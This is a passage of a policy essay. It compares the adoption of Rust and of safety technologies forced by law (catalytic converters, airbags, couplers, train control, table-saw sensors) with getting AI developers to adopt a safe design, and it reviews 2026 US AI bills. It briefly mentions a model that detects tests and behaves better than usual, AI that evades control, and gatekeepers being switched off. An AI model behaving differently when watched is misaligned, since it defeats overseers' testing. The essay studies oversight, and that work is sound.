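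Skills mattered too, as they had with Ada. Engineers who knew C++ well would be beginners again in another language. A new component in that language would also have to exchange data with the old code around it.

### How Rust moved the checks

Rust began as an engineer's personal project in 2006. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, adopted it, and the first stable version came out in 2015. Its compiler prevents most memory errors by enforcing rules before the program runs.

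Each piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but not for longer than the owner keeps it. At any one time, either any number of them can read it or one can change it. The browser flaw at Microsoft arose because one part of the program could free data while another still held its address, and code like that doesn't compile under Rust's rules.

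The finished program therefore needs no garbage collector. It still checks some list positions as it runs, when the compiler can't confirm that they are valid, but these checks take little time. The main burden is on programmers, because the compiler rejects some safe programs, much as a gatekeeper blocks some safe actions. The programmer then has to rearrange the code or mark a section as `unsafe`, which relaxes some of the rules.

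This guarantee is far weaker than a full proof of correctness, since a Rust program can still give wrong answers. But Rust's rules are the same for every program, so programmers don't have to write a new specification each time. Writing specifications is the part of formal verification that AI has helped with least.

### What happened at Android

Android's developers began to prefer memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and added support for Rust in 2021. The table combines figures from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). From 2023 on, the comparisons of Rust with C++ cover only Google's own code. They leave out Java and Kotlin, which are also safe and which Google uses for much of the rest of Android.

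| Year | New code | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The move to safe languages begins | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | Most is in safe languages; Rust makes up 21% of new code in C, C++ and Rust | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Rust grows noticeably and C++ starts to decline | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | Rust and C++ grow by similar amounts | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% |
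| 2025 | Rust grows slightly more than C++ | Not given | Below 20% |

The falling share of memory errors slightly exaggerates the improvement, because other vulnerabilities became more common. The figures imply that these rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022, but most were logic errors in Java code and less severe than memory errors. In 2022, memory errors accounted for 36 per cent of all vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of those with the highest severity rating, so a simple count understates the benefit of preventing them.

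Google warned in 2022 that correlation isn't causation. Its engineers had also introduced better tools for finding and containing errors in C++. But other projects had used the same tools without seeing such a large change, so the new languages are the most likely main cause.

By 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. Its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. Vander Stoep describes the difference as a more than 1,000-fold reduction. An estimate based on a single bug is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. But even if they eventually found 100 times as many, the rate would still be about 50 times lower than in C and C++.

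The effect on the developers' own work may matter more for adoption. Medium and large changes in Rust were about a quarter as likely to need reversing as those in C++. Rust changes also spent about 25 per cent less time in review and needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers. But, as with the comparison of Ada and C at Verdix, nobody assigned the languages at random, and adding a new component in Rust may be easier than altering an old one in C++.

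The safeguards needed to make up for C++'s lack of safety had also increased its memory use. Chromium limits the damage from memory errors by running parts of the browser in separate sandboxed processes. Each process uses memory, and on Android phones extra processes make the system close other apps and tabs more often. Google saved several megabytes of memory by running its Rust software for a short-range radio inside an existing process. Rust was therefore competing with C++ plus all its safeguards.

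A fair estimate of an alignment tax should likewise compare the safe design with mainstream AI that has filters, monitors and sandboxes. So far this comparison would help a moonshot only a little, because the filters now add so little overhead. It would help more if containing mainstream AI came to require long delays and separate computers.

### Why the old code could stay

Google achieved this fall while most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages, because flaws are concentrated in new code. As people use and test a program, they find its flaws and fix them. Google models the number left in a piece of code as an exponential decay:

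**flaws remaining after t years = original flaws × e^(−t/λ)**

Here λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. In Android and Chrome it is about 2.5 years, so half of the flaws are gone after about 21 months, and new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce that ratio to 3.4.

Suppose a ten-year-old program has grown by a million lines of C a year, and each million lines started with 1,000 flaws. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, about 3,000 are left, but only about 350 of them are in the older half of the code. Rewriting that half would be an enormous job and would remove just 12 per cent of the flaws. If the developers instead kept all 10 million lines of C and wrote all new code in a safe language, about 400 flaws would remain after five years, a reduction of 87 per cent.

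This argument is weakened by the fact that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of known flaws. Undiscovered flaws may be much older. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) points out that the defects AI is now finding have been in shipping code for years. If AI tools find such defects mainly for developers, old code will become safe faster than the formula predicts, but if attackers find them first, leaving old code alone will look much less wise.

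### Adding checks to old code

Developers can also make existing C++ safer without rewriting it. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company switched on a version of the standard C++ library that checks whether each access to a list or similar structure falls inside that structure. In the three-line example, this check would stop the program before it wrote past the end of the name.

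The checks reduced performance across Google's services, including Search, Gmail and Maps, by an average of 0.30 per cent. Compilers now remove many unnecessary checks, and removing one more lowered the average from 0.35 per cent. The checks revealed over 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Crashes caused by invalid memory access fell by 30 per cent.

Google still rolled the checks out cautiously, using them in tests for more than a year before introducing them to live services over several months. A few components remain exempt because their speed is critical. The checks also don't stop a program from using memory after releasing it, a mistake that accounts for about half of Chrome's serious memory errors.

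C++ libraries had left out such checks for speed, but Google, whose enormous computing bill makes even small slowdowns expensive, found that the checks slowed its software surprisingly little. Programmers had presumably kept avoiding them because of a slowdown that better compilers had mostly eliminated. Potential users of a successful moonshot might likewise overestimate its performance penalty, so its developers would need to publish measurements on realistic work as well as improve the system.

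### Voluntary guidance and the 2026 target

Governments began to press for safe languages after Android had shown results. In December 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*. They urged software companies' senior executives to adopt safe languages and publish plans for eliminating memory errors. Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* lists what the plans should contain, including dated phases, staff training and a way to handle code from outside suppliers.

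In 2024, CISA and the FBI said that companies with existing products in memory-unsafe languages should have a roadmap by 1 January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*. Companies should also show how the roadmap would reduce memory vulnerabilities and make a reasonable effort to follow it. The agencies asked for a plan by 2026, not for companies to stop using C by then, despite the headline. Ada was among the safe languages companies could choose.

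The target had no legal force. CISA (2025) described the guidance as voluntary when it was updated with the FBI that January, and no company faced a fine for ignoring it. In August 2026, seven months after the target date, CISA published a review of vulnerabilities recorded in the previous two fiscal years. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that memory errors were still among the avoidable mistakes behind a disproportionate share of real attacks. CISA was still asking companies to publish roadmaps, and Zorz writes that too many had moved too slowly.

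DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who ran CISA's campaign for safer software, helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge. They have since left the government and founded a non-profit to continue the work. They blame an industry that rewards getting to market quickly over protecting customers.

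The US government has meanwhile tried to get flaws repaired faster. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts said the government's promises about it were overblown, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

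The guidance may have helped engineers persuade management to make a switch they already wanted. But Google had started switching four years before the guidance appeared, for its own reasons. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that governments can spread a safer technology by asking for it.

### Translating old code with AI

DARPA tried to make switching easier instead. In 2024 it launched TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme to automate the translation and produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write.

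A mechanical translation is fairly easy. Galois and another company, Immunant, had already built a tool, C2Rust, that does this, but most of its output has to go in `unsafe` sections because it handles memory just as the C program did. Safe Rust requires information that the C code doesn't contain, such as which part of the program owns each piece of data. The translator also has to decide which behaviour to change. An exact translation of the three-line example would reproduce the overflow, so a safe one has to reject or shorten the long name.

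AI systems can often infer the missing information. In February 2026, Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, used AI coding agents to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines. Kling thought it would have taken months by hand. If each of Google's 10,000 developers worked at that speed, they could translate a billion lines in about eight weeks.

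That figure is far too optimistic for most software. Kling directed the agents closely and could check their work unusually well, because the old and new versions had to give byte-for-byte identical output on a large set of tests. Many old programs have few tests, and some have users who depend on the programs' bugs. In December 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt announced a goal of using AI to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030, then clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft wasn't rewriting Windows in Rust.

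AI could also make translation less necessary. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries rule out memory errors in the tested parts of the existing code, so the libraries' maintainers can get much of Rust's benefit without switching languages. If AI tools routinely make existing code safer in this way, Rust could lose part of its advantage. A moonshot could lose its advantage similarly if ordinary alignment research improved mainstream AI enough.

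### Whether AI could follow the same path

Android's developers switched once a safe language was about as fast as C++, and they kept adopting it because it also saved them work. This is a reason to work on reducing the alignment tax after a moonshot first succeeds. A safe but slow design might go largely unused for decades, as garbage-collected languages did in operating systems, until somebody removed the speed penalty.

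Rust also spread one component at a time. Chromium's engineers replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, and left the rest of the browser in C++. Each replacement was small enough to test and reverse, and each made the browser a little safer. A trained neural network has no such separate parts. The same weights may contribute to writing a polite letter and to planning a cyberattack, so a developer can't replace only the dangerous part of a model with a safe design. Developers can move particular tasks to a safe system or put a gatekeeper around the model, but they would have to replace the model itself all at once, with one that is good enough at everything its users need.

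AI developers have an easier task in another respect. They already replace whole models every few months, so they have no equivalent of a billion lines of old code. The newest models are usually the most capable and therefore the most dangerous. If developers used the safe design only for new models, they might remove most of the danger quickly, much as Android's developers did by using memory-safe languages only for new code. But this would work only if nearly all frontier developers did it, whereas Google could make Android safer even if Microsoft changed nothing.

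Time is the greater difficulty. Rust took nine years to go from a personal project to a stable language. Android's developers then took about six years after they began moving to safe languages to bring memory errors below a fifth of vulnerabilities, and much of the industry still hasn't published a plan to switch. Attackers exploited memory errors throughout, but never did enough damage to prevent the transition from continuing. An equally slow transition to safe AI would leave mainstream AI in use for most of the acute risk period.

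## Laws that forced safer equipment on unwilling industries

CISA could only ask software companies to plan a move to safer languages. Legislatures and regulators have sometimes gone much further and ordered an industry to meet a standard that its existing products couldn't. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe this as a way to make companies bear costs that their products impose on other people. In the United States, this approach cleaned up car exhaust within about a decade but took much longer with airbags and trains. It failed with table saws, although a working safety device had been on sale for more than 20 years.

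### The parts of a technology-forcing rule

The best-known example is the 1970 amendment of the Clean Air Act, which required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons than 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. The test measured a car's exhaust over a set driving cycle, and cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. Manufacturers faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold without a certificate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the deadline by a year. According to LexPlug's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a summary of the court case that followed, manufacturers seeking a postponement had to show that they had tried in good faith, that the technology still wasn't available and that a delay was essential to the public interest.

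The Act didn't name a device, so, as Equitable Growth (2016) points out, companies were free to develop or license anything that met the standard. Other rules have made an industry install equipment that a few companies already used. A law requiring companies to use the result of a successful moonshot would be closer to these rules, because somebody would already have built the safe system.

### Why both sides bluff

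Companies facing such a rule usually say they can't comply. Sometimes this is true, but the regulator can't easily tell because it knows less about their engineering than they do. The regulator threatens to stop their sales, but closing a major industry would also hurt the government, so companies have reason to doubt the threat.

Suppose complying would cost a carmaker $300 million and losing a year's sales would cost it $2 billion. It should comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 15 per cent. If no carmaker complies, the government would have to close the whole industry to enforce the law, so the chance might be only 5 per cent. If one large rival complies, people can still buy cars, so the chance might be 60 per cent. Each carmaker therefore does best by copying the others, as in a Stag Hunt, and a single large company can make the threat credible by complying.

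### Car exhausts and the catalytic converter

The catalytic converter eventually met the standard. It passes exhaust over metals such as platinum to turn the pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the converter, so the EPA also had to make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel.

In spring 1972, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, Volvo and International Harvester asked for the one-year suspension. The EPA refused, and all but Volvo went to court. Quimbee's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* notes that only one car met the limits in the test data, and none was shown to keep meeting them for 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, agreed that the technology wasn't yet available. The EPA had adjusted the manufacturers' data and concluded that the companies hadn't proved their case.

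The court sent the decision back in February 1973. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) doubted that the EPA would use its power to shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. He also worried that if one carmaker equipped its factories to comply and the EPA then gave the others a last-minute reprieve, the most diligent company would be selling cars that drove worse than its rivals'. He thought granting a year's delay early would do less harm, especially since the 1974 standards were already demanding.

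In April, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) granted the extra year but set interim standards that required cuts of roughly 60 per cent across the country and 75 per cent in California. Most 1975 cars still needed a converter to meet these lower standards.

The oil crisis brought further delay. In December 1973, a Federal Energy Office official supported keeping the interim standards for 1976 and 1977 to save fuel, according to the Congressional Record. The full cuts took effect only in 1980 and 1981. But the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that manufacturers introduced a converter for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in 1975, and in 1981 one that also removed nitrogen oxides.

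The penalty was modest. A review for the California Air Resources Board found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total car sales, and that car prices didn't seem to reflect the full cost of the equipment. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that today's cars are 99 per cent cleaner than those of 1970 and attributes most of the improvement to the catalytic converter.

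### Airbags and a regulator that kept changing its mind

The airbag rule began at almost the same time but didn't take full effect until the late 1990s. The Department of Transportation proposed it in 1969 and soon required new cars from July 1973 to have "passive" front-seat protection, which works without the occupant doing anything. Carmakers sued, and in 1972 an appeals court accepted that the department could demand technology that didn't yet exist. But it blocked the rule because the crash-test dummy was specified too vaguely to give repeatable results.

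General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then stopped. In 1977 the Department of Transportation issued a new rule requiring passive protection, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. The department cancelled the rule in 1981, under President Reagan, and the insurer State Farm challenged the cancellation. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the department had acted arbitrarily. The department had reasoned that carmakers would comply by installing automatic seat belts that people could detach, but it hadn't considered requiring airbags instead.

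The judgment forced the department to reconsider, but it didn't order anyone to install airbags. In 1984 the department chose a compromise in which carmakers would phase in passive protection from the 1987 models, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws that met certain conditions. Too few states did. Several carmakers then found that customers wanted airbags, and in 1991 Congress required them in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

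Gerard and Lave argue that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects whether the technology spreads. The two car rules support this. Congress wrote the exhaust standard and its deadline into law, so the EPA could postpone them only briefly. The airbag rule was controlled by a department whose policy changed with the president, so a carmaker that waited had a good chance of seeing the rule withdrawn.

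Airbags had saved about 50,000 American lives by 2017, according to government estimates. Early ones also killed nearly 300 people, many of them children. One reason was that the official test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so the bags had to inflate with great force. Manufacturers were in effect designing to the test, which left out people of other sizes.

### Couplers, air brakes and shared equipment

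In the 1880s, railway workers joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding a link into place as one car rolled towards the other. They slowed trains by climbing along the roofs to turn hand brakes. In 1889, coupling accidents killed about 300 workers and injured some 6,800. The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993) says the railway unions strongly supported safety laws.

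Better equipment had existed for years. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had put it on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. Some companies went much further, and by 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80 per cent of its freight cars, according to notes from Stanford University. Eli Janney patented a workable automatic coupler in 1873, but by 1893 only about a quarter of American rolling stock had automatic couplers.

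Progress was slow partly because railways exchanged cars, and an automatic coupler works properly only with another of a compatible type. If a quarter of cars have automatic couplers and cars are paired at random, only one coupling in sixteen will join two equipped cars. Even at 90 per cent, nearly a fifth of couplings would involve an old car. A railway that paid for new couplers therefore got little of the benefit until the others did the same.

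Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, signed in March 1893, gave railroads until January 1898 to adopt automatic couplers and put enough power-braked cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* lists these among the first substantive federal safety requirements. The fine was $100 per violation. Workers injured by illegal equipment could also sue, and the railroad could not argue that they had accepted the risk.

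The regulator extended the deadline to August 1900, and the railways then largely complied. Coupling accidents fell from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902, even though the railways employed more people by then. The industry had already tested rival designs and settled on Janney's type, so the law mainly had to make every railway buy it at the same time. AI developers have a similar problem, because a safe design used by only one of them would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

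### Positive train control

Positive train control stops or slows a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) traces official interest in automatic train control to a study Congress ordered in 1906. In 1922 the regulator of the time made 49 railways install early devices on about 5,000 miles of track. The National Transportation Safety Board made its first recommendation on the subject in 1970, after a collision in Connecticut. In 1997 it called for a modern system on all lines used by passenger trains. The railway regulator replied in 1998 that the technology had to become more affordable, and in 2004 it found that the costs still outweighed the direct safety benefits.

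On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had apparently been texting. Thirty-four days later, the president signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

The economic case had hardly changed. The regulator estimated that the system would cost about $14 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, with maintenance alone costing over nine times the safety benefits of $90 million a year. About 95 per cent of deaths on American railways involve trespassers or level crossings, which the system doesn't address.

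A more advanced version might have let the railways run more trains and use less fuel. The regulator thought the business benefits could reach $4 billion a year. But the advanced version would have cost more and made the deadline harder to meet, so most railways installed a basic one with little or no commercial value. A rule with a tight deadline can leave an industry with the cheapest design that complies.

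By 2015 most railways were going to miss the deadline for installing positive train control. Fortune (2015) reported that BNSF, the second-largest freight railway, was considering suspending services if Congress didn't move the deadline. In September, Union Pacific told customers in its *Positive Train Control Update* (2015) that it would be late, despite having about 1,000 people working on the system. A month later, Union Pacific (2015) said that without an extension it would take steps including refusing to carry toxic gases. It expected to have spent $2 billion by the end of the year, so its difficulties were real, but it was also making a threat. That October, Congress gave the railways three more years, and up to another two if they had installed the equipment.

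Those last two years were different because the regulator had no power to extend them. The Government Accountability Office's *Positive Train Control* (2020) found that only 4 of the 42 railways had finished by the end of 2018, and that no others finished in 2019. Most of the remaining work was testing, especially making each company's locomotives work on other companies' tracks. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

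The delays harmed people. The safety board counted 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that the system could have prevented. People may also switch off a safeguard after it is installed. The Congressional Research Service describes two crashes in which someone had switched off a train's control system, one in Spain in 2013 that killed 79 people and one in Germany in 2016. Developers could likewise switch off a gatekeeper that slowed their AI down, so a law requiring one would need continuous checks that it was running.

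### Table saws: a proven device and no mandate

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. In 1999, the founders of SawStop invented a sensor that detects skin touching the blade and stops the blade within milliseconds, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

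SawStop's founders petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for a mandatory standard in 2003, and saws with the device went on sale in 2004. According to the Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), it began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would allow a cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres when a probe representing a finger moved into the blade at one metre per second. SawStop's saw had passed every run of this test with cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres, and a rival saw from Bosch did equally well.

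Table saws cause about 49,000 injuries a year that need medical treatment. Manufacturers had tried a cheaper remedy, a better blade guard, which a voluntary standard has required since 2010, but the number of injuries didn't fall. An industry analysis found that over half of those injured on saws with the new guard had taken it off first.

The Commission estimated that its rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 to $2.32 billion a year. This seems slightly too high, because the final calculation counts the full cost of all injuries, even though the Commission assumed the device would prevent only 90 per cent of that cost. Correcting this gives about $1.1 to $2.1 billion a year, which is still a large net benefit.

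But the device would add $193 to $651 to the cost of making a small portable saw, and the cheapest such saws sold for $129. The Commission expected total sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, warned that prices would more than double and that some companies would leave the market.

Patents made this worse. In 2017, after SawStop complained, a US trade tribunal barred Bosch from importing its saw. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that another alternative, from Felder, comes only on industrial saws costing $15,000 or more. SawStop promised to give up one important patent once a rule took effect (Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024)). In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A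 Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), the two commissioners responded that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had just sued Felder.

Peter Feldman became acting chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2025. That August, the Commission's *CPSC Withdraws Rules That Are Outdated, Fail to Advance Safety* (2025) announced that the agency was dropping the proposal. Feldman objected to rules that reduce consumer choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage, and SawStop's parent company is German. The withdrawal became official on 29 September (Federal Register (2025)), and any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal.

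A moonshot could face the same objection if one company owned the safe design, because a law requiring that design would give the company power over all its rivals. The funder could avoid this by making the design available to everyone on fixed terms before anyone proposed a law.

### California's electric-car quota

In 1990, California required that 2 per cent of the cars the largest carmakers offered for sale in the state be emission-free in 1998, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. In practice this meant electric cars. General Motors had a working one, but its heavy batteries gave it a range of less than 100 miles. In 1996, after a panel of experts found that better batteries wouldn't be ready in time, the state dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. Carmakers then sued over the 2003 quota, and the state rewrote it.

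But California kept the programme and let companies that exceeded their quota sell credits to those that fell short, which later gave Tesla valuable income. Batteries became far cheaper, partly because of demand from phones and laptops, and by 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in the state were electric or plug-in hybrids. The original rule had failed because it demanded a large improvement from carmakers, who didn't control the crucial component, the battery. In 2025 the federal government revoked California's permission to enforce the latest version of the rule, and California is contesting the decision.

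### When forcing works

In the table, "universal use" means use in all new products or, for railways, on all equipment or routes the law covered. Costs are in the prices of the time, and those for couplers and converters are rough.

| Case | Technology when the rule began | Added cost | Measurable? | Foreign rivals bound? | What moved it | Years from working device to universal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
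| Couplers and air brakes | On sale | Probably under $100 a car | Yes, by inspection | Hardly any existed | Injury statistics and unions | 27 to 31 |
| Catalytic converter | Prototypes | A few hundred dollars a car | Yes, by exhaust test | Yes | Smog; a 1973 ruling delayed it | About 9 |
| Airbags | Prototypes | About $320 a car | Yes, once the dummy was precise | Yes | 1983 Supreme Court ruling | About 24 |
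| Positive train control | Partly working systems | $50,000 a mile and $55,000 a locomotive | Yes, by staged tests | Yes, on US tracks | 2008 Chatsworth crash | About 30 |
| Table-saw sensor | On sale | $193 to $1,002 a saw | Yes, by test probe | Yes, if sold in the US | Nothing comparable | 22 so far |
| Electric cars in California | Working cars, poor batteries | Thousands of dollars a car | Yes, by counting sales | Yes, the largest sellers | 1996 battery review, then lawsuits | 30 so far |

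Officials could measure compliance in all six cases, so a good test is probably necessary for a rule to be adopted, but it isn't enough. Costs and benefits explain little about which rules were adopted. Congress required positive train control even though its costs far exceeded its benefits, while the Commission dropped the saw rule despite its large expected net benefit. Table saws injure about 135 people a day, but in separate accidents, none of which made national news as the Chatsworth train collision did.

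Cost relative to the product's price seems to matter more. Converters and airbags added only a few per cent to the price of a car, whereas the sensor would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws. Positive train control added under 3 per cent to the cost of a new $2 million locomotive, but over 70 per cent to the cost of the $75,000 used locomotives that some small railways run. Those railways got extra time and exemptions.

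An act of Congress eventually backed each of the four technologies that reached universal use. The other two depended on agencies, which could reverse their own decisions. Relief from the rules helped when it was short or came with an interim standard, but did more damage when companies could expect another extension. Covering imports also helped, because domestic carmakers couldn't lose customers to dirtier foreign cars. A similar AI law could cover foreign models sold in the country, but not those that foreign companies and governments used in their own countries.

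Compliance would be easy to measure for guaranteed safe AI, because an inspector could run the proof checker on each certificate. The inspector would still depend on the specification, which could leave out an important harm, as the airbag test did. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a brain emulation shares a trustworthy person's values. Both designs would probably also have a much larger tax than a catalytic converter. Time is also a problem, because even the fastest of these changes took about nine years after engineers had a working device. A disaster might speed up the process, but an AI disaster could be the catastrophe that the moonshot was meant to prevent.

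These cases probably make technology forcing look more effective than it is. Historians write about the catalytic converter because it worked, while proposals that die in committee leave few records. Suppose governments considered 100 such rules and 20 worked. If scholars studied 80 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures, the literature would contain 16 successes and 8 failures, and a reader would conclude that two-thirds of such rules work. The table-saw case is well known partly because an inventor with a financial interest kept pursuing it for 22 years. Safer devices without such an advocate may never have reached the proposed-rule stage.

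## Whether law and liability could make AI developers adopt a safer design

A law to get developers to adopt a successful moonshot's safe design could take three forms. A design rule would require developers to use it. A safety standard would require them to show that their AI reaches a certain level of safety, which lawmakers could set so high that only the safe design met it. Liability would leave the choice to developers but make them pay for the harm their AI causes, which might make a safer design cheaper overall. The main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 rely on safety standards, liability and emergency powers. None requires a particular design, as one would expect before any moonshot has succeeded.

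### What officials and courts would have to measure

| Legal route | What somebody must measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule | Whether the developer uses the design wherever the law requires it | It favours whoever owns the design, and may outlast the design's usefulness |
| Safety standard | How likely the AI is to cause serious harm | Nobody can yet measure this well for a general-purpose model |
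| Liability | How much harm occurred and what caused it, and for negligence also what a precaution would have cost | Developers pay only afterwards, and can't pay more than they own |

A safety standard avoids picking a winner, but a strict one is very hard to check by testing. Suppose a model carries out a billion tasks a day, and a regulator allows it one seriously harmful action a year on average. The chance of harm per task must then be below 1 in 365 billion. A developer that runs n tests without a failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about

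**3/n**

It would therefore need about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, as many tasks as the model performs in three years of ordinary use. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

A mathematical guarantee could in principle meet such a limit without any of these tests, so a strict enough standard would in effect require guaranteed safe AI. But the guarantee depends on a world model, and testing couldn't show that the world model was wrong less than once in 365 billion tasks either. The regulator would have to accept an argument about the model's assumptions instead.

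Regulators are a long way from being able to make developers adopt a safer design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and finds that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that there is also no independent market for checking AI systems, so the government would have to do it at first.

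### What the bills of 2026 would require

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without real human oversight, or evading control.

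The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether its precautions were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that smaller developers would need an outside check only on whether they follow their own safety framework.

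Under the July text, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. This test is weak. A model expected to bring $500 billion of benefits could in principle pass with a 10 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $200 billion. It could pass even if a much safer design offered nearly the same benefits, because the test compares the model with having no model.

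The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order and $1 million for breaking most of the bill's other rules. Deliberately defying an emergency order would also be a crime. For a developer earning $4 billion a month, the fines would be about 7.5 and 0.75 per cent of daily revenue, so it might rather pay the smaller one than adopt a safe design that lost it a tenth of its customers.

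Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. The journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it sets a federal minimum for AI rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), they compare it with two newer proposals and find that it contains no binding federal safety standards.

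Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. This would favour a moonshot's design if officials licensed only models with strong evidence of safety, but they could just as easily license ordinary models with better filters.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require human oversight of the developer's research. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said the bill would mean Americans' safety "never depends on a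 company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three bills, as published or described, requires a quantitative guarantee. The FRONTIER Act quantifies the size of a catastrophe but doesn't cap its probability. The SAFE AI Act could quantify the growth of capabilities, which is different from the chance of harm. But the government would write the act's safety standards, so officials could later add a limit on the chance of harm without a new law. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the best fit of the three for a moonshot that succeeds after Congress has acted.

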